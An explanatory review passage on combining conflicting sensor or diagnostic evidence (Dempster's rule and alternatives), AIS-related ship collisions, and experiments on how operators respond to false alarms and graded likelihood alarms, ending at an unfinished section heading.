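Switching a function off when sensors or models disagree is reasonable if people can manage without it, as pilots can without MCAS. It would be a poor design for a leak warning, because a small leak may reach only one of two detectors, and a system that switched off whenever they disagreed would fail to report it.

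### When two diagnoses conflict

Software that diagnoses faults cannot average possibilities such as "worn seal" and "sticking valve" as it would temperatures, so it has to combine them another way. One method, Dempster-Shafer theory, lets a source assign support, called mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, a program might give a mass of 30% to a worn seal, 60% to "seal or valve", and 10% to "seal, valve or filter". The belief in a worn seal is then 30%, the mass that supports it specifically. Its plausibility is 100%, because none of the mass excludes it. The wide gap between the two figures means that much of the evidence does not distinguish a worn seal from the other faults.

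Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. Each product goes to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, and the conflict coefficient *K* is the sum of all such products:

*m*(*A*) = [sum of *m*₁(*B*) × *m*₂(*C*) over all *B* and *C* whose overlap is *A*] / (1 − *K*)

Dividing by 1 − *K* removes the conflict and scales up what is left, so that the masses add up to 100% again.

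The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how Dempster's rule for combining evidence can go wrong. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The conflict, *K*, is the other 99.99%. Dividing by 1 − *K* gives the tumour 100% of the support, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Similarly, if one diagnostic program at a plant gave a 99% chance of a faulty seal and another a 99% chance of a faulty valve, the crew might be sent to replace a filter to which both had given only a 1% chance.

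The arithmetic is correct if neither doctor can be wrong. The first doctor gave concussion no chance at all and the second gave meningitis none, so only the tumour remains. The result changes completely with a little doubt. If each doctor's opinion has just a 1% chance of being worthless, and that 1% goes to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 1.5%. This remedy is called discounting. Other proposals change the rule itself:

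| Method | Support for the tumour | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 100% | Nowhere |
| Yager's rule | 0.01% | 99.99% to "any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0.01% | 98% to "meningitis or concussion", 1% to each of the other two pairs |
| Smets' rule | 0.01% | 99.99% recorded as conflict |
| Discounting by 1%, then Dempster's rule | 1.5% | 49% each to meningitis and concussion, 0.5% to "any of the three" |

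*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* found the same pattern for the first three rules in a milder version of the example, with chances of 90% and 10%. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* considers Dubois and Prade's result more informative than those of Yager and Smets. That result would also be more useful to a maintenance crew, since "seal or valve" shows which two parts the next test must distinguish.

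*K* could serve as a warning. It is 0 when the sources are consistent and 1 when they conflict totally, in which case Dempster's rule does not work (*FNBT*, 2025). But *K* is an imperfect measure of disagreement. Two programs that both give 50% to the seal and 50% to the valve agree completely, yet their *K* is 0.5. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much, and objects to discounting a source only after the combined result looks wrong.

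*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by setting the weights beforehand from each source's record. The method groups past cases with similar conditions and, where the combined decision was wrong, scores each source by whether it pulled the result towards the correct answer or away from it. On 16 benchmark datasets, this weighting contributed more to accuracy than any other part of the method. However, the datasets came from fields such as biology and medicine, and an industrial plant would have few records of the rare faults that matter most.

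### Ships that trusted the broadcast

People can also miss a conflict because they look at only one source. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Radar locates other ships without relying on their broadcasts. *AIS-assisted collisions* (2026), a review by the Norwegian marine insurer Gard, describes four collisions in which crews relied too much on AIS or did not use radar properly.

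In January 2018, a tanker and a bulk carrier collided in the East China Sea, and 32 people on the tanker died. At one point, the tanker was broadcasting a course of 21 degrees and a speed of 8.8 knots, but it was moving on a course of 358 degrees at 10.5 knots. The officers on the bulk carrier used only the broadcast data to check how closely the ships would pass. A 12-minute forecast of the tanker's position based on those figures would be wrong by about 0.8 nautical miles. In another of Gard's cases, the ship's alarm was set to warn of vessels that would pass within 0.3 miles. With that setting, a 0.8-mile error could easily make a collision course look safe.

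In July 2024, a bulk carrier on its way to Subic Bay in the Philippines hit one of two tankers anchored side by side. Neither tanker's AIS signal was available until about a minute before the collision, but both had been visible on the bulk carrier's radar for 40 minutes. The officer on watch was mainly using AIS data on the electronic chart and did not track the radar echoes. The crew had not used the chart's option to overlay the radar image on the AIS data, which would have shown two echoes without matching AIS signals.

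In 2020, a fishing vessel was lost with all ten crew after a collision. Its AIS had not been working properly until just before the collision. In the fourth case, in which 11 people died in 2022, the main problem was delay. The bulk carrier's equipment classified a fishing vessel as dangerous seven minutes before the collision, but the officers did not select it on the radar until three minutes later.

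Gard suggests that crews come to trust AIS because it is fast and clear and seems authoritative, and gradually stop cross-checking it. *AIS Assisted Collisions* (Forbes-Gearey, 2023) reports several such accidents from another insurer. Both insurers' cases come from voyages that ended in a claim, so they show how reliance on AIS can contribute to a collision but not how often it does.

### When the operator sees something else

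An operator's observation can outweigh a model's estimate if the model did not have that information. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of a leak, and an operator sees frost on a flange, which escaping high-pressure gas can cause. If frost appears in 70% of leaks but only 1% of hours without a leak, the chance of a leak rises to about 59%. This calculation assumes that the model had not already used the frost in its estimate, for example from a camera, because the operator would then be counting it twice.

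*A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that ships' officers practise handling such conflicts. An instructor shows a reassuring AI summary, then adds a contradictory observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the summary's claims, which observations would confirm or contradict them, what is still unknown, and when to call a senior officer. The article is an opinion piece and reports no test results, but a control room could try the drill cheaply with recorded alarms.

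### One figure or two

Accident reports cannot show whether operators do better with one combined figure or with the conflicting readings, because each crew had only one set of displays. A test would have to present the same conflict to different crews, giving some the combined figure and others the separate readings. Until then, a calculation can show what a combined figure leaves out.

Suppose two detectors at the same spot read 2% and 6% gas, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the limit is 4%. Combining the readings gives an estimate of 4% and a 50% chance that the gas level is over the limit. If the operator instead knows that one detector is faulty but not which one, the chance is again about 50%. As with the two 30% leak warnings earlier, an operator who must decide immediately would do the same in both cases.

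With two minutes to spare, the displays lead to different decisions about whether to check with a portable detector. The combined figure suggests that the gas is close to the limit, so the detector would probably also read about 4%, which wouldn't resolve the uncertainty. The separate readings suggest that it would read about 2% or about 6%, so the check is well worth the time.

Knowing the likely cause of the disagreement helps even more. If the detector reading 2% responded slowly in its last test and is nine times as likely as the other to be the faulty one, the chance of being over the limit is about 90%. The message could be "Gas detectors disagree: detector 1 reads 2%, detector 2 reads 6%. Detector 1 is probably faulty (slow in last test). Confirm with portable detector."

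When two readings conflict and the software cannot tell which sensor is wrong, the message should give both readings without identifying either sensor as faulty. When the readings agree within their normal errors, the combined figure is enough. Showing every small difference would make messages about real conflicts hard to notice, and the Air France pilots already had more text than they could use.

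## How operators respond to warnings that are often wrong

A clear message about two conflicting gas detectors is of little use to an operator who has stopped reading the system's messages because most were wrong. Psychologists have studied this reaction since at least the 1980s, mostly in laboratory tasks where students work with an imperfect alarm.

### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting on a warning when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent. Meyer (2001) suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in a simulated production plant.

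In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance. If a leak alarm never misses a leak, the operator has no reason to watch the gas readings while it is silent, even if half of its alarms are false.

People do not always behave this way. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had an aid that sounded in all 40 trials with a failure, but also in 32 of the 40 without one. Others had an aid that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The rest had a perfect aid or none.

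As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. The students who got false alarms also steered worse before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds.

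Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system. The experiment's design may also explain the result, because the aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials. Students could expect an alarm nearly every time and had good reason to look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation, because looking ahead should have made the responses faster.

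In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a steering task while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. One version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters, and another made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the second version, the pilots complied less but steered better. This shows what can happen when engineers lower an alarm's threshold, which increases false alarms and reduces misses. Because both error rates changed, the result does not show that false alarms leave reliance intact.

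### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many false ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites an earlier experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

Researchers have observed two patterns among people who cannot check whether an alarm is true. Some respond to all alarms or to none, which is called extreme responding. Others respond about as often as alarms are true, which is called probability matching. For example, if 30% of alarms are true, they respond to about 30% of all alarms.

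Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms gives worse results than always responding or never responding, whichever is right more often. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 70 times. One who responds to 30 alarms at random is right about 9 times when responding and 49 times when not, or about 58 times in total. In general, if a share *p* of alarms is true, matching is right in a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of cases, which is never more than the better of the other two strategies achieves.

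Which extreme is better depends on the costs. At the compressor example's costs of $50,000 for isolation and $250,000 for an untreated leak, the strategies compare as follows when 30% of alarms are true:

| Strategy | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | $50,000 |
| Respond to 30% at random | $67,500 |
| Ignore every alarm | $75,000 |

Responding every time is cheapest because the share of true alarms, 30%, is above the 20% threshold from that example. If only 9% of alarms were true, ignoring them all would be cheaper than responding, at an average of $22,500 per alarm. A conclusive cross-check costing less than $18,000 would be cheaper still, because the operator would isolate the compressor only for the 9% of alarms that are real.

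Manzey and colleagues suggest that people match because they are reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and hope to catch some of the real events by chance. Responding to only some alarms is a mistake if the choice is random. But an operator who picks out the more plausible ones, for example because a pressure reading is also falling, can do better than by responding to all alarms or none.

### Four experiments with and without cross-checks

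Manzey and colleagues tested 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room. About six containers a minute went through a quality check, where a red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as good. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% to produce predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each participant experienced only one of these values. Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true error counts. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a good container.

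The most common responses to a red light were as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Cross-check | 10% true | 30–50% true | 70% true | 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Mixed | Respond | Respond |
| 2 | 80 | Takes 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Respond |
| 3 | 60 | Takes 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Respond |
| 4 | 60 | Available, but with a third task to do | Ignore | Check | Respond | Respond |

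In the first experiment, participants whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them in the second half of the session. Those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. The averages at the low end resemble probability matching, but they combine people who responded very differently. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 3 responded to every one, and 16 responded to some. Even this last group did not match exactly, responding to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true and 66% when half were true, although each figure comes from only four to seven people.

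Ignoring most alarms earned the most points in those groups, but it would be dangerous where a missed event can kill people. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues recommend rules that require a response to every alarm, as airlines have for collision-avoidance alerts.

The option to cross-check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment, where participants could open an image that showed with certainty whether the container was faulty. Only 2 of the 32 participants in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than half of them, and nobody ignored as many as 90%. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants made the right decision after 98% of them. That fell to 82% when 70% of alarms were true, because participants more often responded without checking.

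An alarm that is correct 10% of the time leaves as much uncertainty as one that is correct 90% of the time. Yet participants readily accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but tried hard to avoid a 10% risk of missing a faulty one.

All this checking may have lost participants slightly more points than it gained them. In the 10% group, each set of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which 4 were true. Checking them all gained about 16 points compared with ignoring them. In the three groups with the lowest predictive values, participants completed about 14 fewer orders per set than those in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. In a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a false alarm, the same caution would usually be worthwhile.

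Participants kept checking alarms when a check took 14 seconds instead of 8, and only 3 of 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. A heavier workload reduced checking more. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to open and close valves to replace coolant. Those whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored at least 90%. Plant managers who expect operators to cross-check weak warnings therefore have to leave them time for it, including during an upset, when operators are busiest.

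Workload also affected how much participants relied on green lights. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when 2% were wrong, but about 40% when 7% were wrong. With the third task, they checked about 9% when 7% were wrong.

Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but such an effect would have been hard to see because the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. The experiments therefore do not refute Dixon and colleagues' finding.

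### Feedback and disclosed error rates

If operators misjudge a system, telling them how well it performs might help. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* tested this with 80 students, who judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. The study used two automated aids, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Half the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

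The table converts the average scores into percentages of correct decisions, assuming that both kinds of error were equally common. The last row shows what students could have achieved by giving the right weight to their own judgement and to the aid, if the errors of the two were independent.

| | With the 90% aid | With the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Student and aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
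| Student and aid, with feedback | 89% | 79% |
| Ideal combination | 92% | 84% |

The better aid did not significantly improve the students' performance without feedback, but with feedback they did almost as well as if they had followed the aid every time. Feedback did not help users of the weaker aid, who performed worse than they had alone. They would have done better to ignore the aid, and better still to use it only for borderline cases.

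The experiment also tested a popular explanation, that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Self-confidence had no measurable relation to how students used the aid. Trust after training had a modest correlation of 0.31 with reliance, but this figure combines both groups, so it may partly reflect greater trust in, and reliance on, the better aid. Feedback changed what students did without changing how much they said they trusted the aid. The researchers suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves.

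Immediate feedback is rarely available in a plant, especially when the operator has prevented the forecast event or an inspection takes days.

Plants could instead tell operators the error rate in advance. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. Software drew a box around suspected mines. It gave a false alarm in 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and in 24% at another, where it missed fewer mines. Only one of the two groups of students was told the false-alarm rate before each block.

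The informed students trusted the software more but did not find mines more accurately. When the software reported mines more readily, the uninformed students did too, although mines had not become more common. The informed students showed no significant shift. The software did not help either group much. Students judged 81% to 82% of images correctly with it, and 84% without it once they had some practice.

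A false-alarm rate may also be the wrong number to disclose. At the setting with a 24% false-alarm rate, about 79% of the boxes marked a real mine, but if only 1 image in 200 contained a mine, that share would drop to about 2%. Knocton and colleagues therefore propose testing the effect of telling users this share, known as the predictive value.

### When people trust a system too much

Students overtrusted the 70% aid, following it often enough to make their own decisions worse. Meyer's participants kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and found them especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students accepted 35% of the false alarms, even though they could read the gauge and knew that the aid gave false alarms.

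Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it more excusable to make a mistake by following a system than by ignoring it. If so, an operator who isolates a healthy compressor because of a false warning may feel safer from blame than one who ignores a real warning.

When operators trust too readily that no alarm means no problem, the error is harder to notice, because nothing happens until the system misses an event. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system helped them monitor other displays. The system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses people caught and the longer they took to respond to them. The problem persisted across three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

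Other studies that Onnasch and colleagues review found that people adjusted their monitoring well. A better alarm system can still make the plant safer even if operators watch less carefully. Suppose there are 1,000 failures. A system that detects 87% of them misses 130, and if operators catch 70% of those, 39 go unnoticed. A system that detects 99.7% misses 3, and even if operators catch just one of those, only 2 go unnoticed.

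The danger comes when the system gets worse and operators do not adapt. If drifting sensors reduced the better system's detection rate to 87% and operators still caught only a third of what it missed, about 87 failures would go unnoticed, more than twice as many as with the consistently mediocre system. This is one reason to report degraded sensors and unfamiliar conditions even when the system forecasts no danger.

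A very unreliable warning system can be worse than none. Onnasch and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's analysis of 22 studies, which puts the threshold at about 70% reliability, with a confidence interval from 65% to 75%. In their own experiment with 65 students, alarms that detected only 69% of failures still improved monitoring compared with no alarms, but the students put in more effort and did relatively worse on another task.

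### From students to control rooms

Most of these participants were students who made hundreds of simple decisions in an hour or two. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) gave 92 participants a more realistic task, operating a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with some staff who knew the process, rather than working operators. Each dealt with three faults, one of which caused a flood of alarms.

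The researchers trained models on logged behaviour to predict whether a participant would fail to control the fault. The best model was right in 89.5% of cases, compared with about 72% for always predicting success, and it identified 78% of the failures. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the most informative inputs. How quickly participants took their first action did not improve the predictions.

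Such a model could alert a supervisor when an operator needs help, but these results don't yet show that it would do so in time. The alarm count covers the whole exercise, and a failed response can cause more alarms, so the model may partly be detecting failures already under way. In a real plant, the software also would not be told which fault had occurred.

Amazu and colleagues' study included an AI assistant that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed steps for recovery. The assistant sped up recovery from the two simpler faults but did not significantly reduce failures in the alarm flood, whereas filtering out less important alarms did reduce them. This result fits the effect of workload in the fourth container experiment, since an assistant's advice gives operators more to read.

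The researchers who ran the feedback experiment expect the basic mechanisms to be similar in trained operators. Operators probably also respond less to alarms that are usually false and check less when they are busy. The exact response rates are much less likely to carry over. Knocton and colleagues point out that trained operators may recognise a false alarm that a student would believe. In the container experiments, responding took one click and a check always gave the right answer, whereas isolating a compressor is expensive and a portable detector can be wrong.

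The biggest difference is probably how rarely operators see warnings. Manzey's participants saw 100 containers in training and then received the exact error counts. In the earlier example of a process upset, the system gave 1,090 warnings in 20,000 hours, 95 of them true. An operator who covers a fifth of those hours would need about two and a half months to see 20 warnings. By then, about one in six such operators would have seen only false alarms and could reasonably conclude that the system never works. A shared record of past warnings would correct that impression.

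Operators learn even less from experience about whether to trust the system when it gives no warning. The same system misses five upsets in those 20,000 hours, so an operator who works a fifth of the shifts would encounter, on average, one missed upset in more than two years. Few people will keep checking the gauges for that long without finding anything. Simulator exercises in which the alarm sometimes fails to sound could expose operators to missed upsets sooner.

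## Warnings with several levels of likelihood

A binary alarm that is right 9% of the time gives the same signal for every warning, even though some warnings are far more likely to be true than others. The model behind the alarm already computes a score for each case, and a score far above the threshold is a stronger reason for concern than one just above it. A graded warning shows operators this difference, so they can respond to the likely warnings without responding to all of them.

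Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested warnings with several levels of likelihood, which they called "likelihood alarm displays". Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers, which came from either a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colour or synthetic speech. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily increase the demands on it. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarms improved monitoring when the tracking was difficult but had no effect on the tracking itself. The experiment had only four participants, so it mainly showed that the idea was worth testing further.

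### How extra thresholds create levels

The levels come from extra thresholds on the same score. In the earlier example of a process upset, a threshold with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% produced 1,090 warnings in 20,000 hours. Suppose engineers keep that threshold and add two higher ones, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, the hit rates at the new thresholds are 83% and 58%. The warnings then divide as follows:

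| Level | True warnings | False warnings | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 58 | 20 | 74% |
| Amber | 25 | 179 | 12% |
| Yellow | 12 | 796 | 1.5% |
| All warnings | 95 | 995 | 9% |

Each level contains the warnings that score between one threshold and the next. For example, 83 upsets score above the amber threshold, but 58 of those also score above the red one, so 25 produce amber warnings. The extra thresholds do not improve the model, which still misses five upsets and gives 995 false warnings. But more than half of the upsets now produce a red warning, which appears about once every 11 days and is usually right. Yellow warnings appear about once a day and are almost always wrong.

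Researchers count silence, or a green light, as a level too, so this is a four-level system.

Many plants already have pre-alarms, which sound at a lower limit than the main alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that such alarms indicate urgency, whereas a likelihood alarm indicates how probable the event is. If a plant uses amber for both kinds of alarm, an operator cannot tell a minor leak that is almost certain from a major one that is unlikely.

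### Which warnings people ignore

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a binary alarm with three-level and four-level warnings. Each of 44 students worked with one system in the simulated chemical plant from the container experiments described earlier. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems had the same detector and the same lowest threshold, so each gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true.

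A red light meant that the product's molecular weight was "too high". The three-level system also had a yellow light for "potentially too high", and the four-level system added amber for "probably too high". As in the first of the earlier experiments, participants knew how often alerts were correct but could not check individual ones. They also ordered chemicals as a second task, as in that experiment.

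| System | Light | Predictive value | Alerts | Answered | Real faults left unanswered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 | 13 |
| Three-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 | 6 |

The last column estimates how many real faults went unanswered by multiplying the number of ignored alerts by their predictive value. The totals are about 13 with the binary alarm (30 × 0.43), 12 with three levels and 9 with four. The estimate assumes that participants were no more likely to answer a true alert than a false one of the same colour, which is reasonable because they knew nothing else about the container.

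Both graded systems significantly reduced unnecessary repairs. By the same arithmetic, participants would have made about 22 with the binary alarm, 10 with three levels and 9 with four. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults. With only about 15 students per system, a drop from 13 to 9 missed faults could easily fail to reach significance, so four levels may have helped a little. Even so, participants would have left nearly a third of the detected faults unrepaired.

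Grading mainly changed which alerts people ignored. Participants answered a total of 38, 28 and 29 alerts with the three systems, and these differences were not significant. With the binary alarm, participants couldn't tell likely faults from unlikely ones, so they ignored both kinds. With three levels, every alert they ignored was yellow, the weakest level, and with four levels, 33 of the 39 ignored alerts were yellow. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the weakest level, where ignoring an alert does less harm. But this level can contain many alerts, and in the three-level system it contained about half of all detected faults.

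The fourth level did not make better decisions possible in this task. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so answering an alert helped only if it was more likely to be true than false. A participant who answered only the red alerts would have made about 17 wrong decisions with either graded system. Also answering amber alerts would have made no difference, since half of them were true. By the estimates above, participants made about 22 wrong decisions with three levels and 18 with four. The extra level apparently helped them find the best strategy, whereas those with three levels lost points by answering some yellow alerts at random.

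Wiczorek and Manzey had already observed the same shift. Thirty of their 60 participants could not check alerts. Of these 30, those with a binary alarm answered about 70% of alerts, while those with a three-level system answered 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the weaker ones, which were amber in this experiment. The predictive values were again 43% for the binary alarm, 88% for red alerts and 29% for amber ones. At these values, the three-level system would have reduced unnecessary repairs from about 27 to 13, and about 9 or 10 real faults would have gone unanswered with either system.

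Participants also trusted the graded system more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people do not see a false "possibly too high" warning as a mistake, because the system presented it only as a possibility. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) similarly found in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that more transparent automation may weaken the cry-wolf effect.

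### A stricter alarm instead of more levels

Participants with four levels answered most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones. They may have treated yellow like green and amber like red. If so, a binary alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this with 60 students by comparing three-level and four-level systems with two binary alarms, one lenient (43% of its alerts were true) and one strict (69%).

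The strict alarm failed to flag about seven or eight of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the lenient alarm. Yet the students who used the strict alarm missed significantly fewer faults overall than any other group. These students all made the same number of errors, which suggests that they followed the alarm every time. The other students received an alert for nearly every fault but missed more faults because they ignored alerts.

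The four-level system improved overall accuracy compared with the lenient alarm, but the three-level system did not improve it significantly. Of the 14 students with four levels, 10 ignored at least 90% of yellow alerts, and half responded to at least 90% of amber ones. If people can only act or do nothing, a level that most of them treat as no alert adds little.

Because a high share of the containers were faulty, the strict alarm could be right 69% of the time and still catch about three-quarters of the faults. When danger is rare, an alarm with a similar predictive value misses far more of the dangerous events. In the upset example, an alarm that sounded only for red warnings would be right 74% of the time but would miss 42 of the 100 upsets.

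A strict threshold can also delay the alarm. If a slowly growing leak takes four minutes to get from the lenient threshold to the strict one, the strict alarm still detects it, but four minutes later. The power grid operator in the earlier example had 12 minutes' notice and a remedy that took nine. A four-minute delay would have left only eight minutes, too few to complete the remedy.

Based on their results, Zirk and colleagues recommend strict binary alarms, but they doubt that developers will want to build a safety system that misses more events by design. They consider four warning levels a suitable compromise. Another reason to keep weak warnings in a plant is that operators, unlike the students in this experiment, can often investigate before they decide.

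### When grading helps more, or less

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) reports fewer missed events with a three-level alarm system than with a binary one. Thirty students monitored two simulated engines while doing other flight tasks, using the binary system in one session and the three-level system in another. Each system gave 100 alarms, 18 of them true. The three-level system marked 16 alarms as high-likelihood, of which 14 were true, and 84 as low-likelihood, of which 4 were true.

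With the graded system, participants responded to 80% of true alarms, up from 56%, and to 27% of false ones, down from 54%. The number of true alarms they did not respond to fell from about eight to four. The improvement was larger when workload was high.

The graded system did better here because its top level contained 14 of the 18 real events, or 78%. In the container experiments, the red level contained only about half of the real events. People respond to nearly all top-level warnings, so the share of real events in that level largely determines how many they catch. To increase that share without filling the top level with false alarms, engineers need a detector that separates safe cases from dangerous ones more clearly.

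A response also meant something different in the two tasks. In Bustamante and Bliss's study, participants responded by opening a display of the engines' oil temperature and pressure, after which they could still decide that nothing was wrong. Under the scoring rules, checking the display was worthwhile if an alarm had more than about a 14% chance of being true. The binary alarm was right 18% of the time, so participants should have checked whenever it sounded, but they checked only about half the time. The graded system made the choice easier because alarms at one level were true far more than 14% of the time, and those at the other only 5%.

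In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) used a similar task with 40 students. The graded alarm made their decisions more accurate, especially when engine faults were rare. This is encouraging for industry, although the rare faults in this experiment still had a probability of 10%.

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit when student pilots used a three-level alert for nearby aircraft. In their first experiment, the pilots responded faster with three levels than with two when the steering task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. Their steering error was about 7% higher with three levels. In the second experiment, which used a lower alert threshold, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when steering was hard. Colcombe likewise found in a dissertation that three-level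 alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

The design of the alert may explain part of this. In the first experiment, the three-level alert gave about 58 alerts in each 14-minute run, compared with 46 for the binary version, so it interrupted the pilots more often. About half of its middle-level alerts were true, so they gave pilots little help with the hardest cases. The alert level also depended on how close the aircraft would come, and Wiczorek and Manzey question whether such an alert counts as a likelihood alarm.

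### Subway X-ray screening

A graded warning can even lead people to do worse than the software would alone. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked graduate students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage. 30 percent of the images contained one. A simulated aid gave either a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") or a four-level alarm ("Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" or "Safe"). The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Each participant judged 100 images with each type of alarm.

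Zhou measured performance with d′, which rises as people get better at telling images with a forbidden item from images without one. At 70% and 80% reliability, performance did not differ significantly between the two types of alarm. At 90%, participants with the four-level alarm scored 1.87, which was significantly worse than with the binary alarm and below the 2.56 that the aid alone would have scored.

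Participants must have overruled some of the "Danger" and "Safe" messages, because the uncertain messages alone do not explain such a low score. At 90% reliability, only 16 of 100 images received "Warning" or "Possible safe". A participant who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed at random on the other 16 would have scored about 2.3. Perhaps the uncertain messages made participants doubt the whole system, although the experiment did not test this.

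Only 18 participants provided valid data, six at each reliability level, so one or two people could have changed the average considerably. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and binary ones for highly reliable systems. The experiment gives some support for binary alarms in highly reliable systems, but the case for graded alarms in less reliable ones rests mainly on interviews and on trust ratings that did not differ significantly.

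### Combining levels with cross-checks

The other 30 participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Those with a binary alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with a three-level alarm also checked 92% of amber alerts, but they checked only 37% of red ones and repaired the container immediately after the rest. The three-level group therefore made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with about 63 in the binary group.

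The two groups did about equally well, and both made far fewer wrong decisions than the participants who could not check. The group with three levels completed more orders in the second task, presumably because it spent less time checking. Repairing immediately after a red alert carried little risk, since only 2 of the 16 red alerts were false.

This advantage may depend on how demanding a check is. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that graded warnings had no benefit over binary ones when checking became more demanding. Changing the proportions of alert types did not affect performance either. Coloured levels may therefore not make up for checks that take too long.

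### How many levels are useful

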